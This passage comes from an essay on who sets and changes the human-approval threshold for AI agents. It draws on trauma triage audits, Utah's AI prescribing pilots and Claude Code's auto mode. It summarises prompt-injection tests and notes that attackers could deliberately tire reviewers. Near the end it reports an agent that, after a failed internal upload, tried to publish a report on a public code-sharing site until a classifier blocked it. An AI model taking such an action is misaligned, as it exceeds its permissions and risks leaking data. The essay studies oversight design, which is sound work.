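An overall rate can hide where the harm is. Of the 254 patients whom Norwegian hospitals missed in 2023, 38 died. Of those 38, 36 were older than 64 and 37 had been injured in low-energy falls, such as a fall from standing height. These figures don't show that a trauma team would have saved the 38, since older people who fall also accounted for 71% of 230 deaths in the registry, but they do show where to look for misses. All ten missed patients in Bergen had fallen less than four metres, and 14 of the 16 in North Norway had been in low-energy falls.

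Emergency departments have similar patterns. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* found that, in the Kaiser Permanente data, the risk of under-triage was about 37% higher for patients who had recently been in intensive care and 30% higher for those taking high-risk drugs.

An auditor can break an agent's misses down by type of action, customer, language and system. With only 15 misses, some group will look bad by chance, so the auditor should treat any pattern as something to test. If nine of the 15 involved bulk edits, the auditor could check a fresh sample of 200 bulk edits to see whether the problem is real.

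Changes over time are just as easy to misread. At the hospital in North Norway, under-triage rose from 4 of 52 severely injured patients in 2018 to 12 of 58 in 2023. The rate more than doubled, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same. In the agent audit above, the estimate could rise from 27 misses a day one month to 45 the next by chance alone.

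Some signals, such as the number of escalations per day, cover every decision and so show changes sooner than audits do. If escalations fall from 400 a day to 250 after a model update, the agent's behaviour has changed, but only an audit can show whether it is keeping more decisions that it should have escalated. The operator should then start a new series of audit results instead of averaging the old model's results with the new model's.

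A better search for misses can also make an agent's performance appear to worsen. Ringdal and colleagues explain that the death rate among severely injured patients in the registry appeared to rise partly because hospitals had become better at identifying such patients. Similarly, an operator that introduces a model grader may find more misses even if the agent hasn't changed. Continuing the old random sample alongside the new method for a few months would separate better detection from a real decline in performance.

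### A monthly report

Norway's registry sends hospital results to the health regions every year, and its steering committee has defined acceptable, moderately acceptable and unacceptable levels for its indicators. The indicators include both under-triage and the share of records that hospitals complete within three months, so a reader can tell whether a good result might reflect missing data. An agent's audit report should do the same, and name the person who must act on it. The entries below use the sample of 1,000 and the 20 working days, but their other details are invented.

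| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 200,000, of which the agent escalated 8,000 and kept 192,000 |
| Changes this month | New model version on the 12th; same definitions and sampling method |
| Actions outside the log | Edits to project files |
| Unnecessary share of escalations | 82.5% |
| Estimated misses | 27 a day; as many as 80 possible |
| Estimated miss rate | 28%; as high as 53% possible |
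| Severe misses | 2 found in 200 reviews; case reviews attached |
| Compliance with fixed triggers | Agent escalated 1,594 of 1,600 decisions; list of the other 6 attached |
| Causes of the 15 sampled misses | Agent too confident: 9; no trigger covered the action: 5; agent didn't open a relevant file: 1 |
| Possible concentration | 9 of the 15 involved bulk edits; auditor will review 200 more |
| Model grader | Found 40 of 50 known misses |
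| Audit completed | All 1,000 reviews; a second person repeated 60 and agreed on 52 |

The estimated miss rate of 28% is misleading without its upper limit. The two severe misses need attention whatever the overall rate, because two in 200 reviews implies about 20 severe misses in the month, most of which the auditor has not found.

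## Deciding who sets and changes the threshold

An audit can change an agent's threshold only if someone has the authority to act on it. Several parties can move the threshold. The developer chooses the default, the company that deploys the agent adds its own rules, users click "always allow", and in a few fields a regulator must agree. Trauma care also involves several parties, but each one's role is written down.

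### How trauma care divides the work

The American College of Surgeons publishes standards for US trauma centres and has verified hospitals against them since 1987. Every three years, a team of experienced trauma specialists reads patients' records, interviews staff and tours the hospital. A committee of the College then makes the final decision, which may differ from the team's preliminary findings. Designation as a trauma centre is a separate decision, usually made by a government agency. The Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation (2026), which accredits that state's trauma centres, says state law makes the College's current manual the minimum standard for accreditation, with few exceptions.

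Inside the hospital, a surgeon called the trauma medical director has the authority to write and enforce policies for injured patients. The director chairs the committee that reviews the trauma programme's performance, and must attend at least 60% of its meetings without sending a deputy. The director also takes shifts on call, so the person who can change the criteria for calling a trauma team has to work under those criteria. One drawback is that the director is judging a programme he or she runs, which makes the outside inspection more important.

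The American College of Surgeons no longer sets limits on under-triage or over-triage, but hospitals' audits should flag both for review, according to its *2022 Standards Q&A*. The hospital must also tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was, and document that its corrections worked.

A hospital without a review committee fails a critical standard and doesn't get verified, while one that leaves triage accuracy out of its written audit plan fails a lesser standard. A hospital that fails no more than three lesser standards gets a certificate for one year instead of three, and has to correct the problems to receive the other two years. Inspectors therefore mainly examine whether a hospital looks for its mistakes and acts on them. A hospital could pass while still missing many patients, but a strict limit on misses would give hospitals a reason not to look for misses.

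### Who holds these roles for an agent

The company that deploys an agent is in the hospital's position. It knows the consequences of an error, employs the reviewers and can audit the results, so it should be responsible for the threshold. The developer knows more about the model but less about the work, so its default may suit most customers but be wrong for one whose project files control live systems.

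Users know what they want from a task, but they often loosen the threshold without meaning to. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. In practice, many of those rules allowed any command.

Asking users to write a policy in advance doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own policies stopped fewer overreaching actions than people who used ordinary human approval. Agents carried out 148 such actions under the users' policies. Of these, 15 ran automatically, and users approved the other 133 when a rule they had written sent the decision back to them. Most of the failures therefore happened at the approval step, although some rules were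 also too broad to separate necessary actions from unwanted ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners supervise agents depends on risk and trust, but also on time pressure, and it warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company that asks for approval less often because reviewers have kept saying yes may therefore be loosening the threshold because its reviewers are tired.

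### Claude Code's new default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and some who had chosen one without pinning it got a prompt asking whether to switch. Users who had never chosen a default got auto mode and a notice in the product, and could change the setting with a keystroke. Team administrators could set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off.

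Customers on the Enterprise plan or using Claude through the API or a cloud provider stayed on manual approval unless they opted in. Anthropic planned to extend the change to them within about a month, to give their administrators time to review it. Individual users, who have no administrator to examine the evidence for them, had a week to review it.

Anthropic's evidence came from its own attack tests, tests by two outside companies, the experiment with 1,053 testers and a comparison of flagged sessions. Only the last two compared auto mode with human approval. Anthropic commissioned the experiment and ran the session comparison itself.

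One of the outside companies, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If those were the same three models, that is about two attacks in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is evidence that these models resist such attacks, but not for replacing manual approval.

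Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though the most productive teams may have adopted it first. A developer that tests its own product also chooses the cases, the measures and what to publish. Ji and colleagues found much higher miss rates on ambiguous requests, which shows how much the choice of cases can matter.

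The decision may still have been right, because the classifier caught so many more dangerous commands than the testers did that even a good deal of bias in the design wouldn't explain the whole gap. But Anthropic was testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. A bank with trained reviewers and few requests needs a different comparison. It could keep its existing default, plant the same harmless test commands in its own work under both modes, and compare the misses and false alarms.

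On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps the following week for individual and team plans, and would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Anthropic may have tested the other apps, but the data in its announcement cover only Claude Code, and a classifier's record on shell commands is weak evidence of how well it will classify emails or calendar invitations.

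### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah loosens human approval in stages, and a company needs the state's agreement to move to the next one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a named company and a limited period, but only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI system prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the stages:

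| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stops", cases it has to block or escalate, such as when a patient is pregnant. Nolla must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours. The event also pauses the system's independence, so humans review every prescription again.

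The agreement condition shows whether the system usually chooses what a physician would choose, but a system that gave every patient the same cream would score 95% if a physician would have chosen it for 95% of them. The hard-stop condition is closer to a limit on missed escalations. Its strength depends on how many patients should have triggered a stop, because a perfect record on only a few of them would be weak evidence.

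The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence that the system would be safe on its own, because two physicians have checked everything it prescribed. The agreement rate is also imprecise at that point. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Physicians who see the system's choice before making their own may also agree too readily. With two physicians, the state can compare how often they agree with the system to how often they agree with each other, which is a better benchmark than a fixed 95%.

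Other Utah pilots use different numbers. For Legion Health's system, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, clinicians check the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of them, allowing at most four disagreements, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. They check the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rate rises to 99%. Renewing an existing prescription leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than diagnosing acne does, which may justify the stricter test.

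The state's first such pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for the requests the system accepted and those it refused. This separates two kinds of error. Renewing a prescription that a physician would have refused could harm the patient, while refusing one that a physician would have renewed mostly causes delay. In early results presented to the medical licensing board, the State of Utah described the system as generally overcautious and reported that clinicians agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other.

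In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The letter called for the pilot's immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and let the pilot continue. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but practitioners were still authorising every renewal, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

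The state has also tightened the terms by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can leave the first phase, where Doctronic originally needed only 250 in total. Under the old rule, if 240 of the first 250 had been for blood pressure, all other kinds of drugs could have moved on after only ten prescriptions among them. An operator can make the same mistake by loosening all of an agent's permissions because it has handled its most common task well.

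The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also has a conflict, since its objectives include both protecting the public and fostering innovation. Requiring the licensing division's signature and publishing the agreements limit that conflict. The office now also takes proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them.

Nolla's pilot is too new to show whether the gates work. Its first two stages last at least 12 weeks, so it cannot reach monthly sampling before late December 2026.

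### What the law requires

Few laws set a numerical threshold for human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act lets the degree of oversight vary with the risk and does not require a person to approve every action.

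The EU AI Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face, for example, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not refunding customers. Its duties for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, so operators should check which date applies to their system.

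Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations decide which actions need human approval and check that the approval is effective.

Utah's agreements are more exact because they bind a named company to specific agreement rates, sample sizes and deadlines, but they apply only to the pilots that need them. None of these rules requires a company to measure how many bad actions its reviewers stop.

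### The case for and against compulsory approval

Companies save money when their agents ask for approval less often, and a company that keeps a cautious threshold may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal duty to obtain approval removes that pressure and gives an injured person someone to hold responsible. It also produces evidence, as in Utah, where physicians have to examine every early prescription and the state can learn how often they agree with Nolla's system.

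The objection to requiring human approval by law is that the law can't make reviewers pay attention. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and each approval would have satisfied such a law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from lighter rules, though the experiments support them on this point. The agenda also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers deliberately tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

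Formal approval can also shift blame to someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. In Utah, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even in the final stage, when no physician may have read it. That can be fair if the physician approved the protocol and can stop the system, but not if the name merely gives the company someone to blame. The state tries to prevent such blame-shifting by requiring companies to carry insurance or insure themselves.

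The evidence against requiring approval is strongest for frequent, routine actions. It is much weaker for a few consequential actions, where people have time to read what they are approving and often object, as they do with Claude's plans. Some developers already vary the kind of oversight. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

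A better law would require human approval of severe actions and proof that the approval process works, such as a minimum catch rate on planted cases. A regulator would have to stop companies from planting only obvious cases, just as Utah doesn't let companies set their own benchmarks.

### A procedure for changing the threshold

An operator can turn these practices into a short written procedure. One named person owns the threshold, has the authority to stop the agent and doesn't earn more when the agent completes more work. A small committee, including at least one reviewer and someone from the department that pays for errors, examines the monthly audit. The owner writes down the tolerances and their formulas, and records each change with its date.

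| Event | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wants a stricter rule | The reviewer | The rule takes effect at once, and the committee confirms or reverses it at its next meeting |
| Someone proposes a looser rule for reversible actions | The owner | Labelled cases must show that review costs more than it saves |
| Someone proposes a looser rule for severe actions | The committee | A person outside the project checks the evidence, and the rule loosens in stages |
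| The developer changes the model or a default | The owner | The old settings stay, or the agent only proposes actions, until it passes the tests again |
| The agent causes serious harm without asking | Nobody, because the change is automatic | Every action of that kind goes to a person until the committee has found and corrected the cause |

Loosening a threshold takes more evidence when the stakes are higher. In the refund agent's trial month, 15 of 1,500 refunds to new accounts were wrong. The true error rate is plausibly between 0.6% and 1.6%, well below the 5% break-even point, so the owner could loosen the new-account trigger after one month. Raising the spending limit from £200 to £300 would take longer. Reviewing a £250 refund pays for itself if the chance of error is above 0.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the operator would need about 375 refunds in that range without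 an error, or about 590 with one. At 150 a month, that would take two and a half to four months.

Automatically tightening a threshold works only if there are enough people to review the extra cases. Utah can return Nolla to full review because the pilot starts with a few hundred patients. The refund agent makes about 1,000 refunds a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 50 hours, a day's work for nine reviewers. An operator with only two reviewers should send them only the kind of refund that went wrong, and pause any of those they can't review.

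The incident record should include what the agent did, what it could have known, which version of the rules applied, who, if anyone, approved the action, and what harm followed. It should also include the cause, the correction and the date someone confirmed that the correction worked. Near misses should be recorded too. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. Nothing leaked, but the attempt revealed a gap, and another agent might not have had a classifier to cover it.

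Each loosened rule should also have an end date. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the original rule applies again if the state doesn't renew them. If a loosened threshold expires the same way, the stricter one returns when an operator forgets to review the change.
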